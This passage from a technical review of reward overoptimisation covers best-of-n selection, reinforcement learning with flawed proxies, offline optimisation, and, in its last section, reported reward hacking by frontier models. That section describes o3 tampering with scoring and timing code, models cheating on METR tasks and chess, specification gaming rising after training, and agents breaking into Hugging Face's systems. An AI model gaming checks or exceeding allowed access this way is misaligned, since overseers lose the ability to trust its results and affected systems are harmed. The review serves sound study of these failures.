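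Gui and colleagues simulated the three tail regimes using 162 combinations of error distribution, correlation and distribution of V, with 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination. V was evenly spread in only a third of the combinations. Most of the errors were Gaussian, Laplace or Student t, and the rest were proportional to V.

| Distribution of V | True value clearly falls | Still rising at n = 512 | Plateau or unclear |
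|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Two values | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 31 | 6 |

Gaussian errors produced no clear fall with any of the three distributions of V. A fall was less common when V was Gaussian, because a V without a maximum can account for some of the extreme scores.

The simulations also show how soon a decline would appear. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and V evenly spread, the true value peaked at 12 candidates when score and true value had a correlation of 0.5, and at 32 when the correlation was 0.95. If the errors are large compared with the range of V, the peak is near

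n ≈ 1 / P(T > √ν),

where T is a standard Student t variable with ν degrees of freedom. The logarithm of its density falls most steeply at √ν, so beyond that point each extra unit of score is weaker evidence of quality. For 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, the formula gives 4, 11 and 26 candidates. Exact calculations for a two-valued V give 5, 11 and 22 to 24.

A reward model with strongly heavy-tailed independent errors should therefore show a decline within a few dozen candidates. Gui and colleagues gave four reward models both question and answer in maths tests, and the results showed no clear decline with up to 256 candidates. This is evidence against such errors in those models, but it doesn't rule out errors with milder heavy tails, which may cause a decline only with more candidates.

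### Tail excess and the budget cap

Gui and colleagues measure the quality of the top answers with a statistic called the tail excess. It is the average true value of the answers above quantile τ, minus the average over all answers:

T = (1/(1 − τ)) ∫ from τ to 1 of (Q(u) − E[V]) du,

where Q(u) is the average true value at quantile u. If it is negative, the top-scoring answers are worse than randomly chosen ones. Like best-of-n, it depends only on the order of the scores.

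Suppose a developer collects eight answers to each of many prompts, ranks them by score and finds these shares of correct answers.

| Rank (8 = highest score) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The overall average is 0.4375. The top quarter, ranks 7 and 8, averages 0.40, so the tail excess is −0.0375. The same table gives the accuracy of best-of-n for every n up to 8. For best-of-2, the answer at rank j is the higher-ranked of two randomly chosen answers in j − 1 of the 28 possible pairs, so the accuracy is (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 + … + 7 × 0.3)/28 = 0.486.

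| Candidates n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.438 | 0.486 | 0.434 | 0.300 |

The negative tail excess is a warning sign, so the developer limits n to 2, where accuracy is highest. On these data, this improves accuracy by 18.6 percentage points over best-of-8. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the developer picked the best of several noisy results. To avoid this bias, Gui and colleagues measured the benefit of their cap on separate prompts. If the tail excess isn't negative, they keep the full number of candidates.

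### Failures in code generation

In six of Gui and colleagues' 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top four of 32 answers were worse than average. All six used short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark, and their tail excess ranged from −1.4 percentage points for Eurus-RM-7B to −15.7 for Starling-7B. Using the top two answers instead adds a seventh negative combination, on science questions, while using the top eight removes Eurus, whose excess rises to just above zero.

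The incorrect programs with top scores were more polished than other incorrect programs. They were typically about 13% longer, and more of them had valid syntax, defined the requested function and described what it did, but fewer included examples or automatic checks. This suggests that the reward models rewarded presentation, but the comparison can't establish that these features caused the high scores.

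The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus, the tail excess was +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models was also positive for some language models and negative for others. A number of candidates that is safe for one language model may therefore be too high for another, even with the same reward model and task.

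The tail excess was also negative in the one clear failure on maths. In that test, Tulu-3 8B received answers to MATH-500 problems without the questions, and the share of correct answers fell by 0.06. The tail excess for the top 1% of scores was −3.1 points, compared with +5.4 when the model also received the question. The top-scoring answers were shorter than the others, so a preference for long answers can't explain the failure. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final result.

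The budget cap gained an average of 9.2 points in the six coding combinations and 0.85 points across all 65 combinations. Soft best-of-n, with its weighting tuned on the same half of the prompts, gained 9.2 and 0.68 points respectively. The cap has the advantage of also identifying which combinations are at risk.

### Methods that adjust the selection

HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues, also uses true scores to decide how hard to select. For best-of-n, it looks for the n at which the expected true value stops changing:

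∫ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The left-hand side is the derivative of expected true value with respect to n. The bracket is positive for quantiles above e^(−1/n) and negative for those below, so the equation holds when giving more weight to the top answers no longer improves the average true value. HedgeTune can also tune the weighting in soft best-of-n. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, and it assumes the true value has a single peak. The true scores could come from a more expensive judge.

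In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made true value fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-n had a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. They also tested small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak in true reward.

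Other methods don't need true scores. One is inference-time pessimism, the chi-squared penalty method that Huang and colleagues tested on maths and chemistry questions. It weights answers in proportion to their scores instead of exponentially. The developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between the two kinds of weighting separately for each prompt. They scale the scores to between 0 and 1 and give an answer with score r the weight

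[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)),

where λ sets the strength of selection. At α = 2 the weight is linear in the score, as in pessimism, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the exponential e^(r/λ). With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1.0 has 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential, 2.9 times at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2.

To set α, Hsu and colleagues apply the Hill estimator to the gap between each score and the maximum of 1. They model the chance of a gap below g as g^(1/κ), estimate κ from the top scores, and use

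α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts. A large κ therefore leads to more cautious selection.

Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many answers score close to the maximum. At κ = 10, 63% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy-tailed" for a different property, where a few scores lie far beyond the rest, so the wide range of κ that Hsu and colleagues found across prompts doesn't contradict the light-tailed measurements.

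Their theoretical argument for caution at large κ is weaker than they state. They calculate that the distortion from exponential weighting grows like 1/λ² as selection gets stronger, but they omit later terms of a series that are just as important as the ones they keep. With those terms included, the distortion grows only like ln(1/λ). At λ = 0.1, the extra distortion is about 1.1/κ instead of 25/κ. With many candidates, linear weighting then has the better bound only if the proxy's typical error exceeds half of the score range, compared with about 2% of the range under the published formula.

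The experiments support the method better. Hsu and colleagues tested up to 1,024 candidates with several language models and four reward models. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-n eventually lost accuracy, and pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than pessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

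| Method | What it needs | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | Correctness labels for a sample of answers | 9.2 points in six coding combinations, 0.85 points across all 65 |
| HedgeTune | True scores for a sample of answers | About 10% in a test with an artificial defect |
| Inference-time pessimism | A penalty strength | With the weakest reward model on school maths, a 0.9% gain instead of a 5.6% loss; no clear gain with Llama-RM |
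| Best-of-Tails | Scores with a known maximum, enough candidates to estimate κ, and values for λ and κ₀ | Higher true reward than pessimism, shown as curves |

These gains come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Gui and colleagues could not include pessimism or Best-of-Tails in their comparison because their data lacked inputs they considered necessary for those methods.

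### The limits of a finite sample

A finite sample can't be used to rule out extreme scores that are too rare to appear in it. If none of 16,000 texts scores above some level, the chance of such a score could still be as high as one in 5,300, at 95% confidence. Labelling answers as correct or incorrect doesn't remove this limit. If one answer in 100,000 had a heavy-tailed error, the accuracy of best-of-32 would change by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is too little for any of these tests to detect.

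A developer can test the planned number of candidates directly, because only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt needs a label. Testing best-of-1,000 on 100 prompts requires scoring 100,000 answers but labelling only 100. With 100 labels, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The test also wouldn't cover best-of-100,000.

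## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents and design optimisers

Most reinforcement learning agents accumulate proxy reward over many steps, unlike a chatbot that receives one reward for one answer. In this setting, the true reward can switch from rising to falling at a definite point, even if the proxy is wrong in the same way everywhere.

### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state:

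η(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is a linear function of η.

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S · (A − 1) dimensions.

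The proxy reward and the true reward each define a direction in this space, and the angle between these directions measures how much the rewards differ. At an angle of 0°, they rank all policies in the same order. If the angle is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward, so training that starts inside the polytope improves both at first.

The path eventually reaches a face and can't continue straight. It then follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, but this may lower the true reward. The true reward can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face. The path turns further from the proxy's direction at each new face, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this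 path.

### A robot in two rooms

Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and is equally likely to start in either. In the kitchen it can clean or wait, and in the hall it can polish the floor or wait. Let x be the share of kitchen visits in which it cleans and y the share of hall visits in which it polishes. The possible policies then form a square with x and y between 0 and 1.

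The proxy gives 2 points for cleaning and 1 point for polishing, so it equals 2x + y for one visit to each room. But polished floors are slippery, so the true reward is 2x − y. The angle between the two rewards is 53°.

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Path reaches the face x = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
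| Highest proxy reward | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the robot both cleans and polishes more, and the benefit of cleaning outweighs the harm of polishing. Once it cleans on every kitchen visit, it can raise the proxy only by polishing more, so the true reward falls.

The proxy overrates polishing by the same amount throughout, so this fall can happen even if unusual outcomes don't have larger errors. The decline begins when the useful way of raising the score runs out, as in the hospital ward with limited staff hours.

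### A rule for stopping early

Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward, but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, some possible true reward lies at an angle of φ + θ to that movement. That reward falls if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is its length |R| times cos φ, where the length counts only the part of the reward that a policy can affect. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training as soon as

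(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < |R| · sin θ.

(The pseudocode in their paper has this inequality the wrong way round.)

In the robot example, |R| is √5, or 2.24, and sin 53° is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance before the path reaches the face and 1 per unit afterwards, which is below the threshold. Training therefore stops at the face, where the true reward is highest. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 26°, training would continue to the corner under the rule, because no true reward within that angle of the proxy would fall along the way.

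Stopping early loses some true reward when the proxy is better than the designer feared. If polishing were good and the true reward were x + 2y, the angle would be only 37°. With the same bound of 53°, the rule would still stop at the face, for a true reward of 2.5 instead of 3. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer's bound on the angle is too low.

### How often the true reward fell

Karwowski and colleagues tested their account in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They then trained policies on each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure.

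The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on the method used to generate the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. In the preprint of the same work, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) report that the fall tended to be larger at wider angles, with a correlation of 0.29, but that its size had no clear relation to the number of states.

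Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but it often gave up a large share of the true reward. The preprint reports the share lost.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 37% |
| Plain grid | 31% | 22% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |

In some runs, stopping early increased the true reward. A straight-line fit to the runs where the true reward fell suggests that stopping early beat full optimisation on average only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the reward's range, though the points scatter widely around the line. Karwowski and colleagues recommend stopping early when avoiding a fall is essential.

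### Sudden changes in more capable agents

More capable agents can find policies that weaker ones miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
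|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
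| Atari game | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden change in behaviour occurred in an experiment where an agent controlled self-driving cars joining a highway, with average speed as the proxy. Agents with smaller neural networks merged the cars into traffic, which slowed the vehicles behind them a little, but agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This can raise the average even though the stopped cars never arrive. For example, if one stopped car loses 10 metres per second and 20 others each gain 1, the average speed rises by about 0.5.

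In the epidemic simulator, which used data from Austin, Texas, the agent could tighten or relax social distancing each day. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward also included a penalty for the political damage of strict rules when the public saw few signs of infection, and this penalty outweighed the benefits.

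Changes in behaviour that appear only above a certain network size are hard to predict from smaller agents. The jump might occur because a small network can't represent the policy with the highest proxy reward, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Forms of capability other than network size also mattered. In one traffic test, Pan and colleagues let the agent control acceleration more finely, and its true reward fell while its proxy reward stayed about the same. In the Atari game, the proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

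More capable agents also did better in some cases. When the proxy rewarded agents in the Atari game for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully and earned more of the game's own points. A few agents instead exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game went on.

In most cases, the proxy and true reward were still positively correlated after training. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation across 30 episodes of a single policy, so it shows whether episodes with higher proxy reward also tended to have higher true reward. It does not show whether switching to another policy would raise both.

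Pan and colleagues also tested detectors for harmful policies, which compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it rated a harmful policy as more unusual than a harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the epidemic task. Every detector in the main comparison scored below 60% on at least one task, though the samples were small, with at most 23 policies per task.

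### Penalties on states and penalties on actions

The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* requires a penalty on the occupancy measure, not just on action probabilities. The paper tested both kinds of penalty in three of the environments from Pan and colleagues and in a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

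The diabetes test swapped the true and proxy rewards from the earlier study. The true reward was the patient's health, and the proxy put weight on saving money on insulin.

Each figure in the table is the median true reward across five training runs at the best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Epidemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes |
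|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
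| True reward (for comparison) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy made the true reward far worse than the base policy's in all four environments. Penalties on actions prevented this collapse but brought almost no improvement in the epidemic and diabetes tests. A penalty on states and actions together achieved 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward in the diabetes test, but only 11% in the epidemic test.

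In the diabetes test, what was penalised mattered more than which divergence was used. A KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, close to the −47.6 of the chi-squared penalty on states and actions. But *Correlated Proxies* overstates the result when it concludes that penalties on occupancy consistently do better than penalties on actions, because in the traffic test the chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse than either penalty on actions.

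The table also shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer without access to the true reward could not choose the strength this way. However, *Correlated Proxies* reports that occupancy penalties, and chi-squared penalties in general, worked over a wider range of strengths.

A fifth test used a language model, for which the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. A small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. On the true reward, the base model scored 16.37 and the model trained without a penalty scored 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

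### A wrong reward and a wrong prediction

In the traffic simulator, the designers specified the wrong reward, and the agent received it exactly as specified. More experience can't correct the error, because the agent correctly observes that blocking the ramp raises the average speed.

A learned predictor can fail even if the designer has specified the right goal, because it has to estimate the results of options that nobody has tried. Trying an overrated option and recording the disappointing result corrects this kind of error. *Correlated Proxies* also distinguishes prediction errors from a wrong reward, and leaves open whether methods designed for the first problem would help with the second. A reward model for a chatbot can have both problems, since it has to estimate the quality of unfamiliar answers and the human labels it learns from may reward the wrong thing.

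Prediction errors do the most harm when a system can't try anything new. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour, for example because experimenting on patients would be dangerous.

### Why untried actions look too good

Many agents learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After a recorded step with reward r that leads to a new state s′, Q-learning moves the estimate towards

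r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. Some of those actions may not appear in the record, so their values are guesses. The maximum tends to pick a guess that is too high, and the update then passes the error back to the earlier state.

Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. Suppose also that each state has ten actions, that the next state doesn't depend on the action, and that the network adds an independent standard Gaussian error to each estimate. After the first round, the highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. Each further round multiplies the next state's highest estimate by the discount factor γ and adds another 1.54 on average. With γ = 0.99, the average highest estimate reaches 14.7 after ten rounds and tends to 1.54/(1 − 0.99) = 154.

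Taking the maximum over the ten actions repeats the optimiser's curse at every step. If the update averaged over the actions instead, the errors in their estimated values would cancel out. An agent that could act in its environment would also try the overrated action and correct its estimate.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this kind of mistake extrapolation error. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop using a standard algorithm, DDPG, and three kinds of recorded data:

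- a million steps from an agent that was still learning and acted with a lot of random variation
- the experience of another DDPG agent, which both agents used for training as it came in
- a million steps from a fully trained expert.

In all three tests, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The second test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one could act on its own estimates. The gap was large in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent soon chose actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.

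Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second network to propose actions similar to those in the data. The agent draws n proposals, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. As *VGAS* (2026) points out, this is a form of best-of-n. With one proposal and no adjustment, the agent imitates the data, and with unlimited proposals and adjustments it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

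This method matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in every test. Plain imitation did better only when the data came from an expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same problem in Atari games, where the existing offline algorithms it tested did worse than the policy that had generated the data.

### Offline reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

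Research on offline methods still starts from the problem of extrapolation error, although many remedies now exist. *SMAC* (2026) calls errors in value estimates the main problem for these methods and describes three common responses: training the policy to stay close to the data, restricting the actions used in the update, and lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

Conservative Q-learning, the best-known method of the last kind, adds a training penalty that lowers the values of the policy's own actions relative to those of actions in the data. According to *RankQ* (2026), the penalty has no lower limit, so long training can make values drop sharply and destabilise the policy's updates. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Chen, 2025) also warns that too much caution can prevent improvement, and proposes a milder correction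 that combines value learning with imitation.

*Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) notes that when an agent trained offline starts to act and learn from new experience, its performance usually drops sharply at first because the new data differ from the old. The new data can correct overestimated values in the long run, but the agent may have to act badly to collect that data.

Overestimation also appears in applied work. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared several algorithms' value estimates for a robot that plays games with people against the average return in the recorded data, −1.36. All the algorithms tended to overestimate, and conservative Q-learning came closest to the average. The comparison is imperfect because a policy better than the recorded behaviour would also have a higher value.

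### Designs that a model overrates

Engineers face the same problem when they search for a new protein, material or robot body using only past measurements. They often train a neural network to predict a design's quality, then change the design step by step in the direction that raises the prediction. Most combinations of design parameters produce something useless, and the training data contains few of them, so the search can easily find a bad design with a high predicted quality.

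Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, measured the results on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table shows the true score of the best one, averaged over eight trials. The scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Best design in the data | Search with one network | Search with the lowest of several networks' predictions |
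|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
| DNA for protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| Hopping robot controller | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.391 |

Searching with a single network improved on the best known design in five of the seven tasks, though the improvement for the hopping robot was within the noise. For the ant robot, even the best of 128 proposals scored about half as much as a design already in the data, although the network had trained on 25,009 examples. Using the most pessimistic of several networks closed part of this gap. Since the table shows only the best proposal, a typical proposal may have been much worse.

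A conservative objective model lowers the predictions that such a search would exploit. During training, the method takes a real design and changes it in 50 steps to raise the current prediction. It then adjusts the network to minimise

½ · (average squared error on real designs) + α · (average prediction for altered designs − average prediction for real designs).

The second term penalises the network for rating the altered designs above the real ones. If α is too small, the network still overrates the altered designs, and if α is too large, the search can't move away from the data. The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region where training has lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the predictions for designs found this way are on average no higher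 than the designs' true values.

The method was the only one to improve on the best known design in all seven tasks. Its normalised average score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for the search with one network and 0.852 for the next best method. It did about as well as the simple search on the protein and DNA tasks, and its main gains came from the three robot tasks.

Later work sought broader protection. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) argues that conservative models correct predictions only for the designs reached in the first few steps of a search, which are a small part of the unfamiliar region. Its method trains the network to make predictions that are less sensitive to small changes in the network's parameters. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review such methods alongside others that learn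 to generate good designs directly. They still list the exploitation of prediction errors in unseen regions as a central risk.

A network that predicts well on average can also be a poor guide for design. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) proves stronger guarantees for networks trained to rank designs than for networks trained to predict their exact scores. It traces most of the remaining error to the difference between the designs in the data and the nearly optimal designs the search is meant to find. Reweighting the designs during training can reduce this error.

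## Reward hacking observed in frontier AI systems

Outside evaluators of the most capable language models cannot compute the true reward or set the optimisation pressure, as researchers can in simulators. To show that optimisation made a rare exploit common, they would need to know how often the model used the exploit before training, how that rate changed during training, and whether the true reward fell. No published case from a frontier model includes all three measurements.

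### One model with three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

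| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The estimate in the last row uses the unadjusted score, and the one in the first row is closer to the true value. They differ by a factor of at least 24. The model had cheated in every attempt at several of the most informative long tasks, so METR had no data on those tasks once it left out the cheating runs. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model's software skills were not far beyond those of its competitors.

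This is strong evidence of a large proxy error on the tasks that matter most for a high estimate. But the evaluation includes no rate from before training and no comparison between different amounts of training. It also doesn't show that the true value fell, because a model that cheats on a long task may still be as capable as its predecessor.

### Exploits by o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour in o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program it wrote looked up the answer that the scoring code had already computed and interfered with the timing so that it appeared to run almost instantly.

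METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was easier on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function. However, the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agent software was different from that used on HCAST.

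These rates come from single runs, without selecting the best of several. If the 0.7% rate applied to every task and hacked runs always scored highest, the best of 100 runs would be a hack about half the time. At a rate of 30%, hacks are common even without selection. METR also notes that the model receives no reward for its score in these evaluations. If optimisation caused the hacks, it did so during earlier training, which METR did not measure.

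*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* divides reward hacking into four levels: exaggerating surface features such as length, taking shortcuts such as fabricated reasoning, exploiting a judge's biases, and tampering with the tests and tools around the model. The survey claims that models move up these levels as they become more capable. This hypothesis organises the cases, but the cases don't establish it.

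o3's interference with the timing belongs to the last level. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms it looks like causal Goodhart, because the model intervenes in the measurement. The theory of selection can still apply if we treat the model's whole sequence of actions as the outcome, as Wahi suggests for agents. A run that tampers with the scorer is then one possible outcome with a very high score and little true value, and training can make it more common.

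### Hard and impossible tasks

Difficult tasks can raise the share of hacks among successful runs even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose that a run passes by hacking with probability h and passes honestly with probability s. The share of passing runs that are hacks is

h / (h + s).

If h is 2%, this share is 2.4% when s is 80% and 29% when s is 5%. When an honest solution is impossible, the share is 100%.

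According to the newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. This share may be high partly because the models rarely succeeded honestly.

A chess experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, is the extreme case. The models had to win against a chess engine that they could not beat fairly, so every win had to be a hack. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) quotes the revised results, in which o3 hacked in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted to hack in 36% of 123 runs. The formula doesn't explain why o3 hacked so often, because 88% is a share of all runs, not of wins.

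In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested whether task difficulty also changes how often models cheat across all runs. The benchmark gives models multi-step tasks, such as analysing logs, in which they can cheat by taking shortcuts. The hard versions have more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions.

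| Model | Task success, standard | Exploits, standard | Exploits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Impossible tasks also played a part in the most serious incident of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they could pass only by cheating.

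The investigation is good evidence that capable agents will pursue a score at the expense of the score's purpose. It covered about a week of activity and excluded earlier incidents during training, so it can't show whether training had made this behaviour more common.

### Rates before and after training

The best evidence on how training affects reward hacking comes from comparing pairs of related models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%).

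Selection could produce a change of this size. If exploits always scored highest, picking the best of 25 V3 runs would raise the exploit rate from 0.6% to 14%. But the two models differ in all of their later training, so Thaman treats the comparison as an association, not a clean test of reinforcement learning. The breakdown by task type also needs caution, because it gives V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8%, while a single exploit among the 60 steps the paper describes for each type would be 1.7%.

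The true value did not fall in this comparison, as R1-Zero completed 81.2% of the tasks and V3 completed 77.8%. Some exploits count as successes, such as copying a correct answer from a hidden file, but they probably contributed little to these rates. When Thaman closed the most obvious loopholes, the exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models therefore seem to have used most of the shortcuts on tasks they could have completed without them.

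*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The eight test settings included a sales job in which the model could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. The rate of hacking rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, it rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks.

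These pairs show that hacking increased after training, but they measure its rate at only two points. Some of the increase comes from greater capability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress in complicated settings to be able to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long models reasoned before acting. Six models hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Two Claude models hacked at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort.

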